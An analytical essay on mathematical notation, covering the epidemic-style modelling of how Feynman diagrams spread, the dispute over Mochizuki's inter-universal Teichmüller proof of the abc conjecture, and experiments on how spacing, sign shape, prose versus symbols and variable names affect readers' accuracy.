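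Feynman and Dyson themselves disagreed about what the lines meant. Zhang and colleagues note that Dyson introduced Feynman's graph as "a picture of the physical process", and that Feynman disavowed this interpretation. Most historians treat the diagrams as a way to organise calculations without changing the physics, but Wüthrich disputes this in *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise*.

The 114 authors therefore adopted the diagrams in several different ways. Kroll's students adopted the notation with its rules, while Chew's group kept the symbols and rejected much of the rest. Ease of calculation cannot explain why the diagrams appear in the nuclear papers, since many of the physicists who wrote them could not calculate reliably with the diagrams. Habit is a more likely explanation, because the former postdocs often set homework that asked students only to draw the right diagrams, without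 translating them into formulas.

### Adoption as an epidemic

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, modelled the spread of the diagrams as if they were an infectious disease. Kaiser was one of the authors and supplied much of the data. They divided physicists into five groups:

- susceptible (S): people who might learn the diagrams
- incubators (E): people who have met the diagrams but not yet used them in print
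- adopters (I): people who have published with them
- sceptics (Z): people who have rejected them or prefer a rival method
- recovered (R): people who have given them up for good

Each version of the model uses some of these groups. In the simplest, SIR, a susceptible person becomes an adopter through contact with an adopter. The number of new adopters per year is β × S × I/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of adopters, N is the population, and β is the number of people an adopter would convert in a year if everyone else were susceptible. The best fit for the United States starts with 114 susceptible people and 12 adopters in a population of 127, and β is 0.53. This gives 0.53 × 114 × 12/127, or about 5.7 new adopters a year at first. For Japan, β is 1.99 and the initial rate is about 6.8 a year, although Japan has fewer than a third as many susceptible people.

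New physicists join the population and others leave it. If β is 0.534 and adopters leave or recover at a combined rate of 0.0445 a year, each adopter converts about 0.534/0.0445 = 12 people, as long as there are enough susceptible people. Epidemiologists call this number R₀. A disease or an idea spreads if R₀ is greater than 1.

The team went page by page through the main physics journal of each country and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams. Citations would have been a poor measure, because early authors often cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and later ones used the diagrams without citing either. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan, and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. The table gives R₀ for the best fit of each version, with the average error in brackets, measured in authors per data point.

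| Version | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12 (2.8) | 50 (1.8) | 6 (1.5) |
| SEI | 38 (2.0) | 150 (1.6) | 53 (1.4) |
| SEIZ | 18 (1.5) | 75 (1.6) | 19 (1.4) |

Japan comes first in every version. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to the organisation of Japanese physics, which included a new association of particle theorists with its own newsletter, visits to the Princeton institute and a rapid expansion of universities. The Cold War had cut off Soviet physicists' informal contact with American physicists just before the diagrams appeared, and the influential Soviet physicist Lev Landau refused to allow discussion of them in his seminar. Soviet adoption sped up after 1955, when Soviet and American physicists began to meet for extended visits.

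The sizes of the estimates are much less reliable than Japan's first place. The Soviet figure ranges from 6 to 53, and is lower than the American one in SIR but higher in SEI. The paper prefers SEIZ, which fits best overall, but SEIZ has twelve adjustable numbers while each of the others has seven. It also includes SEI as a special case, so it can never fit worse than SEI. Some of the fitted values are odd. SEI gives an incubation time of nearly four years in the United States but only about five months in Japan, where most adopters were also students or postdocs with years of training. SEIZ fitted about equally well whether adopters or sceptics prevailed in the long run, so the paper keeps only the solutions in which adopters did.

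The high values of R₀ come mostly from the long time for which people remain adopters. But the counts are cumulative, so they still include Feynman and Dyson after 1953, although both had turned to other problems by then. Because a cumulative count never falls, fitting the model to it favours a low rate of leaving. In the best SEI fit for the United States, this rate is 2.5 per cent a year, the lowest value allowed in the fit. Halving it and keeping everything else the same would raise R₀ from 38 to about 79.

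A good fit also cannot show that personal contact caused the spread, because the equations assume that it did. The number of authors could have risen similarly if physicists had learned from journals while their field grew. The evidence for personal teaching comes from the letters, interviews and acknowledgements that Kaiser and his colleagues collected. In the three countries, the team knew of only one case of a few physicists learning the diagrams well enough from print alone.

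### Koba and Takeda's transition diagrams

In Tokyo, Ziro Koba and Gyo Takeda developed "transition diagrams" at about the same time as Feynman and for the same purpose. Dyson acknowledged in a footnote that he had seen their letter to a Japanese journal, dated 22 May 1948, which briefly described a method similar to his own.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that power influenced the outcome, as in the contest over the equals sign. In their account, Feynman's fame swayed physicists, and powerful institutions such as Princeton helped his diagrams to beat Koba and Takeda's. Fame is a weak explanation for the early years, since Feynman's reputation had not persuaded the audience in Pennsylvania. The institute did help, by giving young theorists time to learn from each other, and they took the diagrams to their next jobs. But it could not require anyone to use a notation, as the Cambridge examiners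 who spread Leibniz's d's could. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was sceptical of the diagrams at first and obstructed Dyson's efforts for several weeks, until Bethe intervened.

Dyson's papers also offered much more than a short letter could, including full rules and a general method for removing the infinities. A physicist with equal access to both would have had a good reason to choose the Feynman–Dyson version, even if the two kinds of drawing were equally easy to use. Bettencourt and colleagues think Japanese physicists adopted Feynman's diagrams quickly partly because they had already developed similar methods. If so, the two systems were probably similar enough that small differences in usability did not determine which one physicists adopted.

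Ease of use better explains why the diagrams prevailed over Schwinger's method. Schwinger was at Harvard and had made a much better impression than Feynman in Pennsylvania. He also had his own students, who learned something about the diagrams but made little use of them in their dissertations. His method therefore had prestige and personal teaching behind it, but physicists still favored the diagrams. Years later he remarked that Feynman diagrams had "brought computation to the masses". He did not mean this as praise, but it suggests that even he thought they were easier to use.

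## Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture and its new vocabulary

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website setting out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He said that it proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Few people could teach IUT when the papers appeared, whereas most early users of Feynman diagrams learned them from someone who already knew how to use them. Most specialists don't accept the proof. They disagree with his supporters about whether the problem is his unfamiliar language or a gap in the reasoning.

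### The conjecture

The conjecture, which dates from 1985, is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The number d is the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. Typically, d is much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. But for 3 + 125 = 128, which is 3 + 5³ = 2⁷, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30.

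The conjecture is that such exceptions are rare. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil 2012) gives it as the claim that, for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many triples have c greater than d^(1+ε). For 3 + 125 = 128, d is 30. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 30^1.1, or about 42, so the triple is an exception. If ε is 0.5, the limit rises to about 164 and it isn't. Without ε the conjecture would be false, because 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81, 1 + 728 = 729 and so on all have c greater than d.

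### Theaters, strips and links

The four papers ran to about 500 pages as preprints and more than 700 in the journal that later published them. They also rely on much earlier work. Mochizuki's plan for checking the theory by computer, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), lists seventeen background papers from 1995 to 2015 by him and his collaborators. Many of them are about anabelian geometry, in which mathematicians try to recover a curve or other geometrical object from a group that describes its symmetries.

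The proof starts by turning a triple into an elliptic curve, such as y² = x(x − 3)(x + 125). At nearly every prime that divides a, b or c, the curve has a number q, which shows how high a power of the prime divides it. An upper limit on the total size of the q's, in terms of the primes alone, would prove the conjecture.

A *Hodge theater* is a large package of data made from the curve. A *prime-strip* is a smaller package taken from a Hodge theater, with a piece for each prime. It contains some information about multiplication but none about addition. The *Θ-link* (theta-link) joins two Hodge theaters by matching a prime-strip from each, so that q in one corresponds to a list of powers (q, q⁴, q⁹ and so on) in the other.

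Mochizuki explains the idea with a simpler model. It has two copies of the whole numbers, labelled † and ‡, and each number in the second copy is glued to its cube in the first. Then ‡2 is glued to †8 and ‡3 to †27. The gluing preserves multiplication, since ‡6 is glued to †216, which is 8 × 27. It does not preserve addition, because ‡5 is glued to †125, while 8 + 27 is 35.

Cubing a number triples its logarithm, which Mochizuki calls its height. Suppose someone could prove that cubing nevertheless changes the height h by no more than 10. Then 3h would be at most h + 10, so h would be at most 5. This can't be true of whole numbers in general, because their heights have no upper limit. Mochizuki claims that elliptic curves have enough extra structure for a comparison of this kind, and that his "multiradial" algorithm carries it out by describing both copies at once.

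### Years without a verdict

O'Neil, a mathematician and blogger, argued in November 2012 that Mochizuki had not yet proved anything, because the author of a proof has to convince other mathematicians. Supporters organised workshops, including one in Oxford in 2015 and another in Kyoto in 2016. Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who went to Oxford, reported that newcomers got lost in the rapid succession of new notation and terms.

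Ivan Fesenko, then at the University of Nottingham, was the theory's most prominent supporter outside Japan. In *Fukugen*, Fesenko (2016) acknowledged that it had been challenging to study. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia who has followed the dispute on his blog, reports in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (2018) that Fesenko later dismissed sceptics who had not studied the theory continuously for two years. Woit replied that a clear technical answer to the critics would do more to change minds.

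In 2018 Fesenko estimated that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. His estimate is weak evidence for the proof, since people who expect a theory to fail are unlikely to spend two years on it. Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* quotes Conrad, from a Quanta article, as saying that nobody outside "Mochizuki's orbit" would vouch for the proof even off the record. But Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago observed in December 2017 that mathematicians were also reluctant to call it wrong, because they could not identify a definite error.

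### Corollary 3.12

Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018, discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix (2018), in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. Their ten-page note concentrates on Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, which says that

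−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

The formula looks like a statement about ordinary logarithms, but Scholze and Stix warn that each side has its own involved definition. The left side is −Q, where Q measures the size of the q's. The right side is roughly an average of jD − j²Q over several values of j, where D depends mainly on which primes are involved. The number of values comes from a prime ℓ chosen for the curve. If ℓ were 7, which is unrealistically small, j would be 1, 2 and 3. The average of j would be 2, the average of j² would be 14/3, and the corollary would say

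−Q ≤ 2D − (14/3)Q.

Rearranging gives Q ≤ (6/11)D. The conjecture needs an upper bound of this kind because high powers of primes increase Q but barely affect D.

Scholze and Stix argue that the factor j² does not belong there. Without it, the inequality is −Q ≤ 2D − Q, or 0 ≤ 2D, which gives no information about Q.

Their reason is that the two sides come from different Hodge theaters. To compare them, Mochizuki has to specify how the real numbers that measure size in one theater correspond to those in the other. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of these copies of the real numbers, with arrows for the correspondences. If every arrow is the natural one, the j² disappears. If one arrow multiplies by j² to keep it, two routes through the diagram give different answers. For example, when j is 2, one route takes a size of 1 to 1 and the other takes it to 4.

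Scholze and Stix put this to Mochizuki at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, he answered that the routes agree once the data are blurred by certain "indeterminacies", which the theory allows. They thought the blurring would have to be at least as large as a multiple of ℓ², which would make the inequality useless.

Mochizuki's original proof gives little help at this point. He asks the reader to interpret the preceding discussion "in terms of the notation introduced in the statement" of the corollary, and then draws the conclusion.

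### What the labels keep apart

Mochizuki's main reply is that Scholze and Stix wrongly identified distinct copies of the same object. In the model with cubes, "‡2 is glued to †8" becomes the contradiction 2 = 8 only when the reader deletes the labels. Mochizuki stresses that the glued element is ‡2 *and* †8 at the same time, and that the argument depends on keeping both descriptions.

Mathematicians sometimes need such labels. To construct the projective line, the number line with one point added at infinity, a geometer can glue two copies of the number line together so that x in one corresponds to 1/x in the other. This rule also preserves multiplication but not addition. Anyone who removed the labels distinguishing the copies would conclude that 2 = 1/2, even though the construction is valid.

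Scholze and Stix do identify some copies with one another, and they call their simplifications "radical". They say the simplifications make Theorem 3.11, on which the corollary rests, trivial. A supporter can reasonably suspect that simplifications with this effect have discarded the theory's content. Scholze and Stix respond that Mochizuki accepted some of the simplifications, that he could not convince them in a week of discussion that the others were illegitimate, and that the problem would remain if all the details were restored.

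The critics' best point is that labels alone don't justify a comparison. A geometer who builds the projective line from labeled copies also states the rule that relates them, and uses it consistently. The diagram from Kyoto also labels its copies of the real numbers, one for each Hodge theater, but the problem is in its arrows, so restoring the labels does not obviously fix it.

Others are less patient with the labels. In the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (Woit, 2025), the mathematician David Roberts compares using them to two people writing their names on their own copies of the complex numbers in case something goes wrong. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share the critics' doubts. He likens the method to running the two sides of a faulty line of code on separate computers, so that neither gives an error message. Mochizuki rejected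 Boyd's account, and *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) devotes a section to the difference between copies and universes.

Scholze and Stix also complain about missing distinctions. Mochizuki uses the term "pilot object" both for actual numbers, such as q or its powers, and for the abstract generators that stand for them in a prime-strip. The Θ-link matches the abstract objects, while the corollary needs to compare the sizes of the concrete ones. Scholze and Stix added the words "abstract" and "concrete" themselves because they found that Mochizuki did not properly separate the two. Each side therefore accuses the other of treating two things as one. A notation can safely omit a difference only if the difference does not affect the conclusion, and the two sides disagree about whether it does here.

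### Publication and after

In 2020 the journal of Mochizuki's own institute in Kyoto accepted the papers. He was its chief editor, though he took no part in the decision. Woit (2020), in *Latest on abc*, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts were publicly saying it was flawed. The papers appeared in 2021. Scholze reviewed them and wrote that the argument for Corollary 3.12 "is not a proof", a comment recorded in a Physics Forums thread, *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*.

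Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has tried to rebuild the theory. Joshi (2024) called the original papers "quite opaque and labyrinthine" and announced a completion of the proof. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki never established that the many distinct structures he compares exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to say they cannot exist. Joshi says his own work supplies them. Mochizuki and Scholze reject this, and Woit knew of no other expert who had checked Joshi's proof and could explain it.

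Two efforts to check IUT with Lean, the proof-checking language, are also under way. Mochizuki wants to use Lean mainly to communicate, since he considers the disputed logic "very simple and elementary". He describes a vicious circle. Mathematicians won't study the papers until they see a clear summary, but when he gives them one, they find it inconceivable that abc could follow from anything so simple. He met the same frustration, in a friendlier setting, when explaining the theory to Lean experts. He reports that a skeleton of Lean code finally conveyed the logic.

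By April 2026 Mochizuki's group was early in the first of five stages, the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. The code was not ready for the public, and Mochizuki admits that its success depends on how well the reader already understands IUT. His account of the work also adds new abbreviations, such as SHE, IPL and APT, and an intermediate "Theorem 3.11.5" that is not in the original papers. A skeleton can be logically correct and still assume the disputed comparison, so outsiders need the missing details to judge it.

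The other effort, Project LANA, began preparatory work in 2023 at ZEN University, a Japanese online university. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a sympathetic popular book about IUT. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises an interim report from July. Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. The papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the q-pilot's size are "tautologically equivalent", or how one of the algorithm's several possible outputs comes to match the data fixed by the input. The project is suspending judgment because the difficulty might come from a real gap or from its members' lack of understanding.

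### Bad exposition or a missing step

The vocabulary is a good explanation for the delay before 2018. A reviewer who meets an unexplained step in familiar mathematics can usually tell whether it is routine. In IUT, the justification for such a step might have been somewhere in hundreds of pages of unfamiliar definitions, or in the seventeen earlier papers. Once Scholze and Stix had translated the relevant terms, other number theorists had a specific objection to discuss.

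The new vocabulary is a weaker explanation for what happened next. Scholze had already written in December 2017 that he could not follow the proof of Corollary 3.12, and had been saying so since soon after the papers came out. LANA's members had years to learn the language and could talk to Mochizuki, but they got stuck at the same step. Joshi, who believes in the general strategy, also thinks something is missing. These findings are not fully independent, because everyone since 2018 has known where to look. But if the logic is as simple as Mochizuki says, someone should be able to write out this one step in a form that other specialists accept, and in eight years nobody has. A missing argument therefore seems the more likely obstacle, though the vocabulary made the gap much harder to find.

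Lean could settle the matter in Mochizuki's favour but probably not against him. Timothy Chow, another mathematician who commented on Woit's post, notes that a failed attempt to formalise the proof would show little, because Mochizuki could always blame the people who made it. Only a formal disproof of abc would rule out his proof, and Chow doubts that anyone expects one.

On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and several other major conjectures with the company's AI, Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that they first released only the statements in Lean, with the proofs to follow. Alpöge said the key was finding "the right definition", so new concepts may well have been necessary, as Mochizuki always maintained. But a proof by another route would not show that Corollary 3.12 follows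 from Theorem 3.11.

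## Experiments on reading formulas

Mochizuki introduced new symbols and new ideas together, so we cannot tell from his readers' difficulties how much trouble the symbols alone caused. In an experiment, a psychologist can change only the appearance of the mathematics and count the mistakes. Most such experiments use school algebra and student volunteers, so they are better evidence about errors in short tasks than about how specialists read long papers.

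### Spacing and the order of operations

By convention, multiplication comes before addition, so 5 + 2 × 6 is 17 and not 42. The space around the signs has no mathematical meaning, although people writing by hand tend to leave less of it around a multiplication sign. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested whether spacing affects how readers apply the rule. They asked 51 undergraduates to decide whether equations like this one were true for all values of the letters:

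```
w+n   *   r+k   =   r+k   *   w+n
```

The asterisk means multiplication. A reader who follows the spacing adds w to n and r to k, then multiplies the two sums. Both sides are then the same product in a different order, so the equation looks true. It is false, because when w, n, r and k are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 = 11 and the right side is 3 + 4 × 1 + 2 = 9.

Each student judged 240 equations, with spacing that supported the order of operations, conflicted with it or was even. In half of the equations, a student who wrongly added before multiplying would still answer correctly. Accuracy on these was only 2 percentage points lower with misleading spacing than with helpful spacing. On the other half, where the order of operations decided the answer, it was 38.7 points lower, falling from about 94 per cent to about 55 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Landy and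 Goldstone left out seven students who had done badly on evenly spaced equations. Of the other 44, all but one did worse with misleading spacing.

The first half of the equations makes this experiment convincing. If odd gaps only made formulas unpleasant to read, the students would have made more mistakes in all the equations, including the first half. They also did better with helpful spacing than with even spacing, though the helpful gaps looked as unusual as the unhelpful ones.

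The students got a reminder of the rule in the instructions and a tick or a cross after every answer. By the end, the difference had shrunk to 14 points. Some students realised that the spacing was influencing them but still could not ignore it.

Readers might have taken the wide gaps for invisible brackets, so Landy and Goldstone tried other ways of making symbols look grouped, including drawing ovals around them and using neighbouring letters of the alphabet. In a + b * 3 + 4, for instance, the neighbours a and b encourage a reader to add first. Of 65 students, 36 were more accurate when the neighbours were multiplied and 14 when they were added. This effect was much smaller than that of spacing, but because alphabetical order doesn't resemble brackets, it supports the broader explanation that readers tend to calculate with whatever they see as a group.

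The first experiment used gaps of up to 12.7 millimetres between symbols about 3 millimetres across. Few printed formulas are spaced that widely, so 38.7 points is probably far more than ordinary typesetting could cause.

### Replications, in and out of the laboratory

*Proximity and precedence in arithmetic* (2010), a follow-up by the same researchers, had readers calculate answers instead of judging equations. Readers tended to work out the more tightly spaced part first. They also tended to give larger answers when the whole problem was more spread out.

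In a preregistered online study, *Spatial Biases in Arithmetic*, the Kraków psychologists Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues (2025) repeated one of these experiments with 201 adults. Their example is 3 × 4 + 8, with 20, 36, 18 and 38 as the possible answers. The correct answer is 20, adding first gives 36, and the other two are near misses. The adults were faster and more accurate when the spacing matched the order of operations. Partial η², the share of variation in scores associated with the spacing after setting aside other known sources of variation, was 0.10 for accuracy and 0.29 for speed.

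These averages hide a large difference between people. Twenty-five of the 201 participants scored below 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options, in at least one condition. In the full report, Sroka, Obidziński and colleagues (2026) describe outliers who were very accurate with helpful spacing and nearly always wrong with misleading spacing. Without the 25, the effect on accuracy disappears and the effect on speed rises to 0.42. Excluding people because they did badly is bound to reduce the effect on accuracy, so the second analysis probably understates it. Still, most adults seem to reach the right answer despite misleading spacing but take longer, while a minority follow the spacing almost every time.

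Not every replication has worked. Closser, Chan and Ottmar (2023), in *Resisting the urge to calculate*, gave college students similar problems online and found no overall effect of spacing on accuracy or typical response time. Mixing helpful and misleading spacing may be part of the reason, since a student who has just had to ignore misleading spacing may go on ignoring spacing when it would help. It can't be the whole explanation, because Landy and Goldstone also mixed their equations at random and found a very large effect.

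The effect does appear in ordinary homework. In an online exercise on the order of operations, 2,152 American pupils worked until they had answered three problems in a row correctly. The first three problems had normal spacing, and all of these pupils needed more than three. Those who then received helpful spacing took 5.9 problems on average, those who kept normal spacing took 6.1, and those who received misleading spacing took 7.0. The difference between helpful and misleading spacing is a Cohen's d of 0.34, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Helpful spacing was only slightly better than normal spacing, so writers probably gain more by avoiding misleading gaps than by adding helpful ones.

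A change of font seems to matter less. In *Test of Times New Roman*, Chan, Linnell and colleagues assigned 121 undergraduates to read algebra on a screen in Times New Roman, in real handwriting or in Kalam, a font that imitates handwriting. When students judged quickly whether two expressions were equal, they were right 81 per cent of the time with Times New Roman and 87 per cent with each of the others. The fonts made no clear difference to finding mistakes in worked solutions or to solving equations. Even the first result is doubtful, because the task had only 16 varied questions and measured ability unreliably. That result was also the only positive one among six comparisons of accuracy and speed, and it would not pass the stricter test statisticians usually apply to so many comparisons.

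### How readers divide a formula

Landy and Goldstone's explanation assumes that people read a formula in groups of symbols. Jansen, Marriott and Yelland tested this with a memory task in *Constituent Structure in Mathematical Expressions* (2000). Readers saw an equation for two and a half seconds, then a blank screen for one second, then a short expression. They had to say whether the expression had been part of the equation.

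Some of the expressions were units of the original equation and others were not. In 5 + 2 × 4, for example, 2 × 4 is a unit because a reader has to work it out as a whole. The adjacent symbols 5 + 2 also make sense on their own, but they aren't a unit because the multiplication comes first.

The first readers were 24 adults from a computer science department, all experienced with algebra. On average, they recognised units in 1.15 seconds, with an error rate of 15 per cent, and the other pieces in 1.35 seconds, with an error rate of 25 per cent. Jansen and colleagues concluded that experienced readers store an equation as a tree of units within units, as linguists describe the structure of a sentence.

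Jansen and colleagues expected no such pattern in 18 Australian pupils aged 12 and 13, who had barely begun algebra. The pupils found the task very hard, but they still did better on units, getting 34 per cent wrong, than on the other pieces, where they got 54 per cent wrong and did no better than guessing. This advantage was much larger for some pupils than for others, and the researchers suggest that there were two distinct kinds of pupil. The evidence for this is weak, because they grouped the pupils by the size of that advantage, and groups formed in this way would differ even if the variation were mostly luck.

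The result for the pupils as a whole is more interesting because they had not yet learned the notation for powers, so they probably did not understand all the equations. They may have grouped symbols by brackets and distance, which usually match the mathematical units because typesetters leave less space around multiplications. If so, layout may help beginners see the structure of a formula before they know the rules.

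Eye-tracking studies, which record where a reader looks and for how long, give some further support. Undergraduates look at multiplication signs sooner and for longer than at plus signs, as if searching for the place to start. In an experiment with 85 undergraduates, adding unnecessary brackets, as in 7 + (6 × 3) − 2, made the most difference when the multiplication was in the middle of the expression, where a reader can't simply work from left to right. But these recordings show only where people looked, so researchers still have to infer how they grouped the symbols.

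### The shape of a sign

An operation is commutative if swapping the two numbers never changes the result, so addition is commutative and subtraction is not. In 1883 the American logician Christine Ladd praised a lopsided sign for "implies" because the relation is lopsided too, since "A implies B" does not mean the same as "B implies A". In *Iconicity in Mathematical Notation*, Wege, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) turned this remark into the testable rule that commutative operations should have signs whose left and right halves mirror each other, as + does.

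Existing notation often breaks the rule. The minus sign and the division sign ÷ are symmetrical, although subtraction and division aren't commutative. The slash in 10/2 is asymmetrical. Of the 59 main signs for such operations in LaTeX, 45 are symmetrical from left to right.

In their first experiment, 30 students at Loughborough University saw statements such as "3 ♠ 4 is equal to 4 ♠ 3" and judged by intuition whether they were true. The spade had no mathematical meaning, so there was no right answer. The students accepted 67 per cent of the statements when signs like the spade stood upright, with matching left and right halves, but only 27 per cent when the same signs lay on their sides. The effect was large (d = 1.02).

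This shows what readers expect from an unfamiliar sign, but not whether a badly chosen one leads to mistakes. In the second experiment, 58 mathematics students spent three minutes learning new signs for the four arithmetic operations. One group learned ◇ and ◆ for addition and multiplication, and ▷ and ▶ for subtraction and division. The other group learned them the opposite way round. Both groups then had three minutes to solve as many problems like 18 ◆ 2 as they could. The first group averaged 64.3 correct answers and the second 52.6, an effect size of d = 0.78.

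Wege and colleagues assigned the students to groups at random but did not check whether the groups were equally good at arithmetic beforehand. They also had no group with neutral signs, so the symmetrical signs may have helped the first group, or the mismatched ones may have confused the second. Many shapes without left–right symmetry, such as a triangle on its side, also point in a direction. The students may have responded to the pointing, because it suggests that the order of the numbers matters.

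About half of the children in the first three years of American primary school answer some problems as if subtraction were commutative. Wege and colleagues suggest that the symmetrical minus sign might contribute. Children also usually learn addition first, which might contribute too, and an experiment with adults can't separate these possible causes.

### Invented symbols and experienced readers

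Unfamiliar signs such as ▷ control for familiarity, because both groups start with equally little practice. Any consistent difference between the groups is then more likely to come from the signs themselves.

The same method can be used to study layout. In *How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system*, volunteers learned the tables for two invented operations and then had to work out which to perform first in a longer expression. More of them succeeded, and did so faster, when the operation to perform first also had the tighter spacing. The operations were new to them, so the result can't come from habits with particular signs. It may still come from years of reading ordinary algebra, in which tighter spacing also usually marks the operation to perform first.

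The method removes familiarity, so it measures only the first minutes or hours of use. The volunteers were mathematics students, but the signs were new to them. Wege and colleagues think their second result arose because a sign that resembles its meaning is easier to remember. Someone who had used ▷ for subtraction for ten years would no longer need the reminder.

Experience can make an effect larger. In Dutch primary schools, misleading spacing did more harm to older pupils than to younger ones, presumably because practice had taught them to rely on the usual spacing. Experts may also learn to see a whole pattern of symbols as a single unit, as practised readers of Frege's script could. A new notation that saves beginners some effort might therefore slow experts down until they have learned its patterns. To find out, researchers would need to train people for months or test specialists on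 material from their own field.

### Symbols or words

Österholm (2005), in *Characterizing Reading Comprehension of Mathematical Texts*, wrote two one-page introductions to group theory, which studies sets of objects with a rule for combining any two of them. One used symbols and the other used only Swedish prose. The difference was like that between "a ∘ e = a" and "combining any element with the identity element leaves it unchanged". He randomly assigned 95 students, 61 from the last year of school and 34 from university, to read one of the texts.

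The students read their text once and then answered six questions about it without looking back. The maximum score was 19. The table gives each group's median score, which is the score of the middle student.

| Readers | Text with symbols | Text in words |
|---|---|---|
| School students | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| University students | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| All students | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Students who read the prose version understood more, although both groups had started with equal knowledge. All 95 also read a page about the Russian revolutions. Their scores on that page correlated with scores on the group theory text in words (0.47), but not with scores on the text with symbols. Österholm concludes that reading mathematical prose is mostly ordinary reading, while reading symbols is a separate skill. In his later review, *Do students need to learn how to use their mathematics textbooks?* (2008), he adds that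 students seem to develop special ways of reading mathematical texts that serve them badly.

He also concludes that university courses do little to teach this skill, because the university students did not score significantly higher than the school students on the text with symbols. This inference is weaker, since only 46 students read that text. The two groups' medians differed by 2 points, which is as large as the gap between the two texts for all 95 students, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance in so small a group.

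The task also put symbols at a disadvantage because participants read the text once and then put it away, which few people do when they want to understand a page of mathematics. An earlier study by Watkins, which Österholm discusses, found that symbols neither helped nor hindered students with little background in mathematics, and might help more advanced ones. Watkins asked students to apply what they had read, whereas Österholm asked what the new concepts meant. Österholm suggests that symbols might help readers learn procedures but make concepts harder to understand.

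In *Equations in Scientific Proofs* (1991), Dee-Lucas and Larkin had 40 undergraduates study proofs of physical laws, either as the usual series of equations or with each equation replaced by a sentence. The students then solved unfamiliar physics problems. Those who had read the verbal proofs did better, even on problems about the content of the equations. Dee-Lucas and Larkin think that equations are harder to process than equivalent sentences and draw attention away from the surrounding explanation.

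Together, the experiments suggest that beginners often understand a short argument better in words. They do not show that mathematicians would be better off without symbols, because no participant had to carry out a long calculation, which is the main purpose of a notation such as Leibniz's. Beginners may also be able to manipulate symbols without understanding them, as some physics students could with Dirac's bras and kets. Such students would do well on some tests and badly on others.

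### Names and syntax in program code

Programming is a useful comparison because programmers can name the same quantity with a letter or a whole word. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# programmers to find defects in short pieces of code. The variables were named with single letters, abbreviations or full words, and every programmer worked with all three kinds. They were on average 19 per cent faster with words than with letters or abbreviations, and their speeds with letters and abbreviations did not clearly differ.

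These readers were experienced and their task was close to their real work, so in that respect the result is more persuasive than most experiments with students. But it does not carry over easily to mathematics. A word such as "price" contains information that the letter p does not, so the versions did not give readers the same information. In a mathematical paper, the author normally defines p nearby, and the reader may then have to copy it through twenty lines of algebra. Programmers rarely rearrange code by hand like this. Words are probably a better choice for a quantity that appears once or twice than for one in a long derivation.

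Stefik and Siebert (2013) applied an idea similar to the invented signs to programming syntax. *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax* compares how accurately beginners used several programming languages, including Randomo, some of whose keywords were picked at random. Beginners were not significantly more accurate with Java or Perl than with Randomo, but they were with Python, Ruby and Quorum. Stefik designed Quorum, which is a reason for some caution about that result. The findings may not apply to professionals, many of whom read Java fluently, but they suggest that wide use of a notation is poor evidence that newcomers will find it easier than an arbitrary one.

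### Advice for writers

The best-supported advice is to avoid spacing that conflicts with the order of operations. In code, `a*b + c` and `a * b + c` both follow this advice, but `a * b+c` does not. Typesetting software normally spaces printed formulas correctly, so the main risk is in code, plain text and formulas that an author has adjusted by hand to fit a line.

Reasonable evidence also supports stating a result before proving it. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990) compared the two orders in three experiments with 70 undergraduates. When the proof came first, as it usually does, students found the text more difficult and remembered it less completely.

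Authors who write for newcomers should probably say in words what each important equation means. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the experiments compared symbols with words and did not test a text that gave both. The added sentences might help, or the equations might still distract readers from them. For a new operation, choosing a sign whose symmetry matches the operation's takes no extra effort. Changing an established sign would be harder to justify, because existing readers would have to relearn it.

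Österholm warns against treating his results as a case for removing symbols from textbooks, and recommends teaching students to read the symbols. His experiment did not test such teaching, but the tutorial on Dirac notation shows that a fairly short course can greatly reduce translation mistakes. Advice to drop equations from research papers would need evidence from the readers of those papers, such as citations and reviewers' judgments.

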